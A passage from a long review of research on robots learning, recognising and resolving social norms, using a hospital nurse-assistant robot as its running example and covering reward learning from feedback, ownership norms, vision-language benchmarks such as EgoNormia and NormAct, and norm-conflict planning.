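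After the text version, they planned one in virtual reality, in which people would watch a simulated robot move through hospital hallways and patient rooms. They would move to a physical robot once the simulated one had proved reliable and people trusted it.

The group has since published studies of parts of this proposal. In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2023) turned to behaviour trees, a common way to program robots using a hierarchy of conditions and actions that determines what runs next. Such a tree could check whether the robot has announced itself before the action "enter" runs. They also discuss challenges they had not solved. No title in Chi's 2024 curriculum vitae refers to a virtual-reality version of the game or to a robot on a ward.

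### How people choose between instructing and evaluating

The study of the teachers is the most advanced part of the plan. For *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. When the robot proposed an action, participants could either instruct it or evaluate the proposal. Most participants (89.5%) used both methods, and their choices depended on the difficulty of the task, what the robot had just done, and its progress so far. In a poster from the same year, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle add that these choices also depend on the trust people develop in the robot as they teach.

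Most learning algorithms accept only one type of signal. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) criticizes such methods for often treating variation in people's feedback as noise, which may lose information. For instance, if teachers tend to instruct beginners and rate more advanced learners, a switch from instructions to ratings would be a sign that the robot is doing well.

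### One likelihood for two signals

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that accepts both demonstrations and evaluative feedback. The learner estimates a reward function with adjustable weights w and plans with it as in any MDP. As in the formula for the simulated orchard, the probability π(a | s; w) that it takes action a in state s rises exponentially with the total reward it expects afterwards.

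When the teacher instructs the agent to take action a_f in state s, the agent changes w to make that action more probable. Over all the instructions it has stored, it maximises the likelihood

L(w) = Π π(a_f | s; w)

When the teacher instead rates the agent's action a with a number f, the agent changes w to reduce

−f · log π(a | s; w)

A positive rating raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of f. Both signals therefore adjust the same weights.

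The robot at Ms. Jones' door shows how instructions and ratings differ. With the earlier scores of 6 for walking in and 5 for announcing itself, it walks in with a probability of 73%. Suppose the only weight it can change is a penalty x for entering unannounced, which starts at 0. An instruction to announce itself pushes x up with a force of 0.73, the probability of the wrong action. If the robot walks in and gets a rating of −2, the force is 2 × 0.27 = 0.54. If the probability of walking in were 99%, the instruction would push with a force of 0.99, but the rating with only 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Under this formula, criticism changes the robot least when it is most confident in the wrong action, which is a good reason to let teachers give instructions as well.

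Hsiung and colleagues tested the learner on a five-by-ten grid of cells in five colours. The agent had to learn a reward value for each colour to reach the goal and stay out of prohibited rooms. The teachers were programs, some of which rated the long-term consequences of the agent's behaviour, given its current habits. Under one such teacher, agents that valued future rewards highly reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted agents broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the teacher's long-term ratings and the agent's treatment of each rating as a judgment of its latest step. For example, a robot that correctly approaches Ms. Jones' door might get a bad rating because the teacher predicts it will barge in next, and so learn to avoid the door.

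Results were better when the teacher judged only the latest action, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. Agents that valued future rewards highly learned to reach the goal and broke few norms. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed this kind of rating with instructions, a larger share of instructions tended to reduce violations, while a larger share of ratings tended to improve success in reaching the goal. They considered 70% instructions and 30% ratings the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. Their programs chose between the methods at random, whereas Chi and Malle found that people choose systematically.

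Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, combined this approach with evidence from people. Participants who taught norms to a simulated robot used both kinds of feedback, choosing between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. In the algorithmic part, the robot again learned from modelled teachers in a grid world, and it learned to reach its goal with minimal norm violations. It learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms it may pass through instead of how to move within each room. This is plausible, since one remark about a room of ten cells replaces up to ten remarks about individual steps.

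In these studies a norm is little more than a colour or a room to avoid. As described in the last section, a robot with a learned reward function also cannot tell a norm from anything else that lowers its reward. The reported results do not show the algorithm learning from human teachers, which matters more for the proposed game. People might teach less consistently than the programs, or they might teach better because they choose their methods well.

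### Trust between teacher and robot

Teaching a robot can also affect how much the teacher trusts it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024), Chi and Malle randomly assigned participants to either teach a virtual robot interactively or supervise it. Over 15 trials in a healthcare setting, the robot went from frequent mistakes to nearly flawless performance while participants reported their trust in it. The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' when the robot made early mistakes. The teachers also trusted it more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

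This is encouraging for a hospital that wants its nurses to tolerate a robot's mistakes while it learns. But the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers presumably had less influence on it than they believed. Their greater trust in the robot on other tasks may also have been unjustified, since there is no evidence that it was more capable in one group than in the other. A nurse who has trained a robot to deliver medicine might therefore leave it alone with a confused patient too soon.

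Deeper involvement in teaching a robot does not always lead people to view it positively. In a controlled study reported in Tarakli's (2026) doctoral thesis on robots that learn from children, people who were more deeply involved in teaching felt more invested, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

### A robot that learned what belongs to whom

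One system, described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), learned norms from remarks and then acted on them with a physical body. The paper starts with the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has claimed that the mug is Casey's, forbidden the robot to pick it up, and implied a general rule about Casey's things.

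Their system separately stores rules, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone", permissions and prohibitions for particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. It treats actions as allowed unless it has a reason to consider them forbidden. If it assigns a 75% probability to Alexis owning a wallet, and Alexis is the only person it has on record, then it gives the prohibition on throwing the wallet away a certainty of 0.75. It follows the prohibition if this certainty exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

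The rule learner works from examples. Suppose someone allows the robot to throw away a red napkin that nobody owns, then forbids it to throw away a red cup that belongs to Xuan. The learner starts with the broadest rule, never to throw anything away, and adds conditions until the rule covers the cup and as few allowed objects as possible. The condition "if it is red" would wrongly forbid throwing away the napkin, so "if someone owns it" is better. When a person later allows something that a rule forbids, the learner adds an exception.

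People can also state rules directly. Tan and colleagues, following the philosopher Paul Grice, assume that speakers leave out details that are clear from the situation but do not state a rule more narrowly than they mean it. The robot may therefore narrow "Don't touch my stuff" to "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it" if the permissions it knows about require this, but it does not widen the rule to cover other people's belongings.

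To guess an owner without a claim, the robot uses an object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. It can also reason backwards from a prohibition:

P(owned by A | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned by A) · P(owned by A) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot knows that it must not throw away owned things, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that a notebook is Alexis's and a 20% chance that it is Blake's. They could own it jointly, so if one person's ownership is independent of the other's, the probability that somebody owns it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. When a person forbids the robot to throw it away, the probability rises to 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% for Alexis and 0.2 / 0.6 = 33% for Blake.

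With only this rule, the robot also becomes certain that *somebody* owns the notebook, because it has no other explanation for the prohibition. Likewise, if a nurse stopped it from dropping a used syringe in the bin because needles go in a special container, it would conclude that the syringe belongs to someone. The correction is ambiguous, as "No, not in here" was, but here the robot could either be missing a norm or have a wrong belief about the object. Tan and colleagues handle this with a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the instructions contradict the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners. They would have preferred to reason about both together but had no principled way to assign prior probabilities to the rules.

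The robot was tested in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people who owned five blocks each. It had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up the second person's blocks and not to collect red ones. The table shows how accurately its learned rules predicted what was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

| Robot's knowledge of the owners | Told about all blocks | Half | A quarter |
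|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 40% to 80% certain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. When information was scarce or uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even where their predictions were right.

In a further test, the robot had to throw away or collect all the blocks except where a norm forbade it, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average in each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would make 15 mistakes when throwing away and 8.75 when collecting. For throwing away, this is a weak baseline, because 15 of the 20 blocks have owners and a robot that refused to throw anything away would make only five mistakes. That robot would be useless, so a count of mistakes is a poor measure when a needless refusal counts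 the same as a destroyed possession.

The physical trials are a video demonstration of a Baxter robot in three scenes, without measurements. In the first, the robot is clearing the table when a user calls, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It then leaves the other red objects alone too, correctly guessing that they also belong to the user. In the second, another person tells it to throw away something of the first user's, and it refuses and apologises. When that person claims to be the sole owner, the robot obeys. It evidently cannot check such claims, so someone could get another person's property thrown away by lying about who owns it. In the third, it generalises from a few permitted and forbidden blocks to a rule against picking up anything owned.

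The system cannot represent some norms as stronger than others, so it treats taking a colleague's pen and destroying her passport as equally forbidden. It also learns only norms about its own actions and cannot represent borrowing, because borrowing involves time.

### Several kinds of feedback at once

Recent work on reward learning uses a wider range of feedback but does not address norms. Besides ratings, demonstrations and corrections, Metz and colleagues included comparisons between two courses of action, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions. They simulated all six in ten environments, including ones with walking bodies and motorway traffic. Descriptions generally produced the best results, but demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. In some environments, agents with learned rewards performed much worse than agents trained on the true reward.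 The simulated corrections came from expert programs. Metz and colleagues kept only those that improved the score, but corrections from human teachers are not guaranteed to do so.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type and then combined the models. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead infer a single reward function R from all the data D, with a separate likelihood for each type of feedback m:

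p(R | D) ∝ p(R) · Π p(D_m | R)

They cover demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, and report that learning from them jointly worked better than learning from any single type. They do not model corrections, but their treatment of stops comes close to a nurse's "No!" The probability that a supervisor stops the agent at a given step rises with the harm already done:

h = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δ_t)

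Here Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one, λ is how strict the supervisor is, τ is the current step, and ρ discounts older mistakes. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a robot with no earlier mistakes enters a room unannounced. If that is 2 points worse than announcing itself, the supervisor stops it with a probability of 63%. If it is only 0.2 points worse, the probability is 10%. A stop therefore multiplies the odds that the action was 2 points worse rather than 0.2 by about 6.6. A bare "No!" can thus carry information about demand, but it doesn't show which feature of the situation caused the objection.

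To learn from verbal instruction and correction, a robot has to understand words. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, three models learned from live human feedback, and the one that interpreted what speakers implied as well as what they literally said came close to human performance. Tarakli's thesis proposes ECLAIR, a framework for robots to interpret the varied verbal feedback that children give.

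A robot that runs on a large language model could probably sort remarks like the nurse's without a menu, and its training text would suggest that people keep quiet during examinations. But that text would not cover the habits of a particular ward, which the robot has to learn from the people there. Baraka and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), argue that the current focus on robots learning alone from massive datasets is overshadowing research on learning through interaction with people. The robot also has to remember a correction after the conversation ends. If it stores the nurse's correction for the next shift as "be quieter in patients' rooms", it is assuming that she meant every room.

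## Recognising the setting and the norms that apply in it

A robot that has stored the nurse's remark as "be quieter in patients' rooms" can follow it only if it recognises that it is in a patient's room. Context recognition is the ability to work out the current context from what the robot perceives and already knows. This ability is separate from knowing the norms, so a robot could store every rule in the hospital's manual and still talk during an examination because it mistook the doctor for a visitor.

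When the nurse said "No, not in here", the robot may have misread the context or lacked the norm. The simplest way to find out which is to tell the robot what context it is in and let it try again. If it now keeps quiet, it had the norm but had not recognised the context. If it goes on talking, the norm is missing or too weak.

### One room, many contexts

Even within one patient's room, the norms for a robot bringing medicine depend on who is there and what they are doing. The norms in this table are invented.

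| Ms. Jones is… | What the robot has to notice | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| alone and awake | her open eyes | announce itself and enter |
| asleep | her closed eyes, the dim light, the hour | come back later, unless the dose is urgent |
| with a doctor | the doctor's role and what the doctor is doing | wait outside |
| with a visitor | that the other person isn't staff | announce itself, but not say what the medicine is for |

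These contexts are nested: all four occur in a patient's room, which is on the ward, so the norm of quiet and the ward's hygiene rules apply in each. A narrower context adds a norm or replaces one, as when waiting replaces announcing during an examination. Designers therefore don't have to write out the whole set of norms four times.

Contexts can also combine. For example, Ms. Jones may be asleep while a visitor sits by the bed. Three yes-or-no features (asleep, doctor present, visitor present) give eight combinations, and eight such features give 256. Designers can ignore most of these combinations, because a feature needs its own context only if it changes at least one norm. They would include sleep, for instance, but not a new vase of flowers.

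A person's role is harder to recognise than whether they are asleep. A woman in ordinary clothes may be Ms. Jones' daughter or the ward's doctor on her way home. The robot's own role also affects which norms apply, as Malle and colleagues noted in 2019, so a robot that delivers medicine and one that keeps patients company can face different norms in the same room. They also pointed out that the relations that identify a context unfold at different speeds. A robot that classifies the setting only when it enters the room will miss the change when the doctor finishes the examination and stays to chat.

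### Norms and contexts as evidence for each other

Checking every relation that might matter would take too long. Ten people and objects in a room form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each group can stand in many relations. Malle and colleagues proposed that the agent attend only to the relations that would confirm or rule out its current guess about the context. The agent can base that guess on the first few norms that come to mind, as in the mixed model of activation described earlier. It can then use the guess to predict further norms and test these predictions by watching whether other people follow them.

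Suppose the robot reaches Ms. Jones' door and sees somebody in ordinary clothes bending over the bed. It considers a visit 70% likely and an examination 30% likely. Then a nurse looks in and waits outside. If nurses wait during 80% of examinations but only 10% of visits, the robot should revise its estimate:

P(examination | nurse waits) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%

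It can now expect lowered voices, and if it hears laughter from the bed, it should revise the estimate again.

This works only with norms that are specific to their contexts. If nurses also waited during 60% of visits, the probability of an examination would rise from 30% to only 36%. Many norms would be weak clues to the setting, because people in the detection experiment accepted about half of the prescriptions that the researchers had imported from other scenes.

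The method can also become circular. The nurse may be waiting because she is reading a message. If the robot concludes that an examination is under way and then counts her behaviour as evidence that people wait during examinations, its mistake will strengthen the norm that led to it. The simulated agent that mixed up the library and the boardroom made a similar mistake. It would be safer for a robot to learn norms only when it knows the context from another source, such as the ward's schedule.

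Malle and colleagues expected robots to do better in places with few contexts, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, where designers could supply a list of reliable indicators for each context. On a ward, these could include a sign on the door or a doctor's entry in the timetable. In their 2020 plan for the nurse assistant, the teacher states the context during the norm-learning game, and they intended to add a module for recognising scenes later, first from photographs and then from video.

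### Robots with written norms

Several robot architectures also start from a context that someone has already described. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) covers earlier planners of this kind, including a "Socially Aware Planner" that links the current social context to activities of robots and people. Some of these systems keep the norms separate from the task description, so a designer can change a norm without rewriting the planner.

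The post-office robot that Ribino and Lodato describe has three layers. The top layer holds the robot's picture of the world, its goals, its abilities and its norms. The middle layer chooses a goal and the steps towards it, and the programs in the bottom layer carry out those steps. One norm, mentioned earlier, makes the robot give up its seat to elderly customers. Another adds an apology to the plan when the robot bumps into someone.

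The robot in this system also represents what others expect of it, and it may ignore a norm when nobody expects compliance. This resembles the condition of normative demand, applied to one occasion. Before the robot can reason about norms, however, a program has to report that the person at the door is elderly and has no seat, which is the hard part of the scenario. Ribino and Lodato report no test with users, so it is unclear how often the program would be right.

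SONAR, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's architecture, went further in this respect. They ran it on Nao, a small humanoid robot, in casual conversations with people. Participants enjoyed these conversations more, and trusted the robot more, than when it had no explicit awareness of norms. SONAR's fuzzy logic suits context recognition because "standing close" and "speaking quietly" have no sharp boundaries. But the experiment covered only casual conversation, so it provides little evidence that the robot could tell similar contexts apart. The Pepper robot that Ayub and Wagner took through several locations did have to distinguish places, though not different situations in the same place.

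Written norms are easiest to turn into numbers in navigation. The robot in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) plans its path by minimising a cost that is high near objects and within the social space of a person or group. It therefore avoids passing through the middle of a conversation. To join one, it looks for a position near the group's centre that intrudes as little as possible. It recalculates the path at every step and carries out only the first movement. Its designers chose an explicit model of social space because they could understand and tune it more reliably than a learned black box. However, the model covers only distance and grouping, so it would treat a doctor and patient the same as two friends standing equally far apart.

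### Ratings of a robot's actions

Researchers can collect people's ratings of a robot's actions in many scenes and train a network to predict them, instead of writing norms down. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, did this with MANNERS-DB, a set of simulated living-room scenes whose features they varied systematically. Their network also estimates how uncertain it is. *GRACE* (2024) describes the dataset as containing 11,050 annotations of 750 scenes, which rate eight actions, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. A larger version, MannersDB+, covers nine actions by three robots in 1,000 scenes each. Every scene has 29 recorded features, such as the number of people, the direction they face and whether music is playing.

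An average rating is a rather poor record of a norm. A 3 for vacuuming may mean that everybody considers it acceptable but not ideal, or that half the raters find it fine and the other half rude. A low average also doesn't show whether raters see a strong prohibition or a mild annoyance. But the raters in both datasets explained their scores, and these explanations could help recover the underlying norms.

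The original scenes all show a home, but the same arrangement of people can mean something different elsewhere. A crowded living room suggests a party, where a robot may serve food or start a conversation, while a crowded office suggests a meeting, where it should do neither. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds OfficeDB, a set of scenes from five kinds of office space, and trains a network on one place after another, as a robot would encounter them.

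The network receives two versions of each picture. One covers the people with boxes, leaving only the surroundings, and adds ten decoy boxes to hide where the people were. The other shows the people against a blank background. A separate branch processes each version, and a final stage combines the results into nine ratings. While learning a new place, the network also retrains on 60 stored old examples.

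| Method | Average error (scale of 1 to 5) | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings and people separated | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Whole picture, otherwise the same | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters), untrained on the task | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion), untrained on the task | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion), untrained on the task | 0.86 | −0.16 |

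Karpinski and colleagues conclude that separating the surroundings from the people helps, but the gain over using the whole picture is smaller than the variation between their test runs. When the networks could train on all places at once, the one given the whole picture did slightly better. Rehearsal mattered more. After the network had learned the later places, its error on earlier ones rose by only 0.02 with rehearsal and by 0.08 without it. Separating the people from the background took about a quarter of a second per picture at reduced resolution and seven seconds at full resolution, which is slow for a robot entering a room.

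The last three rows show the ratings of vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Their average errors are not much larger, but their ratings hardly follow the differences between people's ratings. This would happen if they gave almost everything a middling score. These models are very small, so their results are weak evidence about larger ones.

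Other researchers treat appropriateness as partly personal. *StARS* (2026) applies the methods of recommender systems, which predict what a particular user will like, to MannersDB+ and to SocNav1, a dataset of ratings of how robots move around people. This could make a robot more pleasant in a private home, but on a hospital ward it could blur the distinction between norms and preferences, since the norm against interrupting an examination still applies when a patient doesn't mind the interruption.

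### What vision-language models notice

In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that machines had made great progress in classifying objects but could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, as in "when this person in this role performs this action in this space". Much of that judgment is now out of date, because large vision-language models can describe such relations in ordinary language. Researchers have begun to test the models' inferences from these relations.

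An early large test was *EgoNormia* (2025), with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed by people wearing cameras. For each video, the model chooses what the wearer should do next and a justification. The questions cover seven kinds of norm, including safety, privacy, politeness and the distance people keep from each other. People answered 92.4% correctly, and the best model at the time about 54%. Most of the models' errors came from poor reasoning about norms rather than misperceiving the scene. Mistakes about which norm should take precedence made up a larger share of the stronger models' errors, and a still larger share of people's.

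These figures date from early 2025 and concern models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they are better evidence of the kind of error models make than of what current models can do. The annotators all came from the United States, and the models received no audio, so they could not detect a raised voice.

The answers are also open to dispute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, had people review some of EgoNormia's labels, and the reviewers often disagreed with them because the labels neglected safety and coordination. For example, when somebody is mowing a lawn, the EgoNormia answer is to rake up the clippings, although the obvious next step is to keep mowing. This is consistent with the high human score, since a person can pick the best of several options and still think none is right.

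Li and colleagues therefore removed the options. In their test, models watch about five seconds of video, propose suitable next actions, and link each one to visible facts and to reasons. The set has 1,420 clips, of which people annotated 190 and a language model the rest. The score for each clip is a geometric mean:

R = (Q_A · Q_F · Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A and Q_F measure how well the proposed actions and facts match the annotated ones, and Q_S measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to each action. A model that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385.

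Most of the models scored highest on facts and lowest on actions. Qwen3-VL 30B, for instance, scored 0.40 for facts and 0.28 for actions. Some failures did concern relations. In one clip, the camera wearer has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player, while the players across the net wait. A smaller Qwen model proposed serving it over the net. It had recognised badminton, but not that the wearer was handing the shuttlecock to another player.

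The low scores do not show that the models behave badly, because several actions are usually reasonable and the score depends on matching those that the annotators happened to write down. When three people each proposed one action for 30 of the clips, their proposals matched the annotations at an average of only 0.26. The 12 models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the same measure across the full set, though Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison between people and machines. Agreement between two trained annotators was only 0.61 on the best action, compared with 0.81 on the list of reasonable ones.

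Models score much higher on questions about simpler scenes. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged situations involving five norms with 98.75% accuracy when they were described in text and 92.5% when they were shown in pictures, compared with about 40% on a part of EgoNormia. The gap suggests that recognising a violation in a scene built to show one is much easier than deciding what to do in an ordinary setting such as a kitchen. The models tested in the 2026 paper were weaker on metanorms, which concern how one should respond to other people's violations.

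### Following a norm that nobody mentions

A user who asks a robot to fetch a parcel will rarely ask which norms apply, so the robot has to notice for itself that there is a queue. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The model receives the robot's view of the scene and an ordinary goal, then plans a sequence of actions. It can reach every goal either by following the norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or by walking straight across the road.

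GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. Zhao and colleagues repeated the trials with hints, similar to the test proposed at the start of this section. Naming the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. They tested other kinds of help only on Gemini 3 Pro.

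| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Sentence from a small model that had seen the scene | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

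A description of the facts helped almost as much as the rule itself, whereas general norms from a database of 150,000 hardly helped. Gemini evidently had most of the norms already but did not connect them to the scene, a step that Malle and colleagues call activation. The description was a strong hint, though, because people wrote it and chose which facts to include. For example, "the tap is running and nobody is using it" implies that someone should turn the tap off.

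Even with the exact rule in their instructions, the three models broke it in more than a third of the trials. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of all trials, but cases in which a model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

Zhao and colleagues do not give a human baseline in their main results, which makes some of the worst results hard to interpret. Unprompted, none of the three models ever returned a shared object or washed a used dish, although overall they reached the stated goal in over 60% of those trials. A person told to do one thing may also stop when it is done, particularly in somebody else's kitchen. The scenes are also synthetic, and their designers decided which norm applied in each.

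### Stored norms or typical judgments

When a vision-language model plans to wait outside Ms. Jones' room, it may have a norm in the sense of Malle and colleagues, or it may be reproducing what people usually write about such scenes. The plan would be the same either way, and the model could probably explain, if asked, that most people wait and expect others to. The difference between having a norm and reproducing a pattern may also be smaller than it seems, since on the theory of Leibo and colleagues people's own norms are completed patterns too. But the model has no entry for this ward that a nurse could read, and no number she could change to set how strongly the norm demands waiting. For a hospital, the practical questions are whether staff can find out which norm the robot is applying and whether they can change it.

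A model can be asked why it chose an action, and the fact-reason-action format that Li and colleagues used makes its reasons easy to read. However, a model can give a good reason for an action it chose on other grounds, and this would lower its score on their measure only slightly. When they kept the correct actions and facts but replaced the reasons with wrong ones, the result still scored 0.83 on a scale where the original annotations mark the top.

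It is more informative to change the scene and see how the model's answer changes. *NormViz* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ only in the behaviour relevant to the norm, such as the number of items somebody gives as a present. The model must correctly classify both images as following a norm, violating one or neither. A model that relies on the setting alone will give both images the same label and fail the pair. Annotators from 16 countries checked the images.

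In *NormGym* (2026), typical judgments are of limited use because the norms are hidden. The learner enters a simulated space where other agents follow one of 50 norms, such as which seats to use or how many agents may be in a zone at once. It watches them comply, sees public markers when one of them breaks the norm, and then has to follow the norm itself, both in the same layout and in a new one. The markers provide evidence of disapproval that a silent observer usually lacks. Under the zone norms, the right action also depends on how many agents, or which ones, are already inside, so the learner has to recognise the social situation as well as the place.

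Telling a model the rule works, but unevenly. In the trials by Zhao and colleagues, stating the rule against entering private rooms raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%, while stating the rule about washing dishes raised it from zero to only 42.7%. Examples from similar scenes also help. On a held-out part of *EgoNormia*, GPT-4o scored 39.8% without examples, 41.3% with random ones and 49.2% with the five best-matching ones. On 11 videos filmed by a robotic assistant, matching examples raised its score from one correct answer to five, while people got eight. Eleven videos are too few to establish much, but they are the only material from a robot in these benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks had a model control a physical robot.

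The model could also recognise the context while a written table, like the starting norm base, supplies the norms. The small model in the *NormAct* experiment is a step towards this. It turned each scene into a sentence about the relevant facts and the norm they suggest, and it named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. That is too unreliable for a ward, but a person can read the sentence before the robot acts. If the robot tells the nurse, "I took this for a visit," she can see that it got the context wrong.

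The table would still have no entry for the birthday party in a patient's room. A model forced to choose from the list might pick "patient with visitor" and send the robot in to announce the medicine during the singing. The model would need the option to answer that none of the contexts fits.

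## Conflicts between norms and how a robot can settle them

A robot that recognises its context correctly may still be unable to follow every norm that applies there. In 2019 Malle and colleagues defined a norm conflict as a situation in which every action violates at least one norm.

Suppose the robot nurse assistant is at Ms. Jones' door with a dose that she needs now. In this example, which uses new invented values, the norm to announce itself has a demand of 0.5, the norm to keep quiet 0.4, and the norm to deliver urgent medicine on time 0.9. If Ms. Jones is asleep, the demand of the norm to keep quiet rises to 0.7. The table shows the demand of the norm that each option breaks.

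| Ms. Jones is… | Announce itself and enter | Enter silently | Wait outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| awake | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| asleep | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the robot chooses the option with the lowest penalty, it speaks when she is awake and enters silently when she is asleep. If the dose could wait, the third column would contain zeros and there would be no conflict, because the robot could stay outside without breaking any norm.

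A clash between a norm and a goal differs from a conflict between two norms. If announcing itself would only delay the robot by a few seconds, it could still do so without breaking any norm. An exception built into a norm prevents a conflict. If the ward's norm is "announce yourself unless the patient is asleep", a robot that silently enters Ms. Jones's room while she sleeps has complied fully. Without the exception, it has broken a norm for a good reason, but the norm still has some force, so perhaps the robot should tell her when she wakes that it was there.

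It is not always clear whether two norms conflict or apply in different contexts. Malle and colleagues would treat a medication delivery as one of the nested contexts described earlier, so that the norm to announce oneself does not conflict with the norm of quiet. But if the nurses also expect the robot to announce itself *softly*, the norm of quiet evidently still applies during deliveries.

### Why conflicts are a problem for logic

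Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, start from a formal definition:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that", so two norms conflict if both are obligatory but nobody can fulfil them together. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) similarly defines a conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. Definitions in terms of pairs miss some cases. If three patients must each get their medicine at eight o'clock and the robot has time for only two, it can fulfil any two of the norms but not all three. The 2019 definition covers this case.

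In standard deontic logic, a single conflict makes every action obligatory. If speaking and keeping quiet are both obligatory, then so is doing both. Doing both is impossible, and in logic anything follows from an impossibility, so the robot would also be obliged to do unrelated things, such as sing. Logicians call this "normative explosion". They can block it, but only by weakening principles that seem self-evident, such as "ought implies can". Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid the problem by having the agent work out the best it can do in its situation, instead of deriving obligations from one another.

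### Planning with norms that the robot may suspend

Their method has five steps:

1. The designer writes each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a formula in linear temporal logic and w is a positive weight. The norm of quiet could be ⟨0.4, G quiet⟩.
2. A program translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of the relevant history, such as whether the robot has announced itself.
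3. The planner combines the automata with the Markov decision process for the task, so that each state describes both the world and the status of every norm.
4. At each time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also whether to keep or suspend each norm. Keeping a norm is free. Suspending it costs w, and its automaton stays where it was, as if that step had not happened.
5. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

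For one norm, the violation cost is

Viol = Σ γᵗ · w, summed over every time step t at which the robot suspends the norm

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 in the tests), which keeps the total finite even if a violation never ends. The costs of all the norms are then added up. The cost of a violation is higher if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer.

The planner handles uncertain results by weighting how bad each one would be by its probability. It also accounts for future violations. As Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) point out, an agent may violate a norm now to avoid a more serious violation later.

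However, the planner is designed for a robot that knows the present state, and a robot at a closed door may not know whether Ms. Jones is asleep. If p is the probability that she is, the expected penalty is 0.4 + 0.3p for announcing itself and 0.5 for entering silently, so the robot should enter silently if p is above one third. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave such hidden facts to future work.

Counting duration can also change the result in simple cases. Suppose announcing itself takes the robot two time steps, while entering unannounced breaks the norm to announce itself for only one. With Ms. Jones awake, speaking carries a total penalty of 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the robot enters silently even though the norm to announce itself is stronger. The outcome then depends partly on how finely the designer divides time.

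### Four tests with a vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, where a person wanders and makes messes. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking to people who are speaking, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 to preventing injuries to people.

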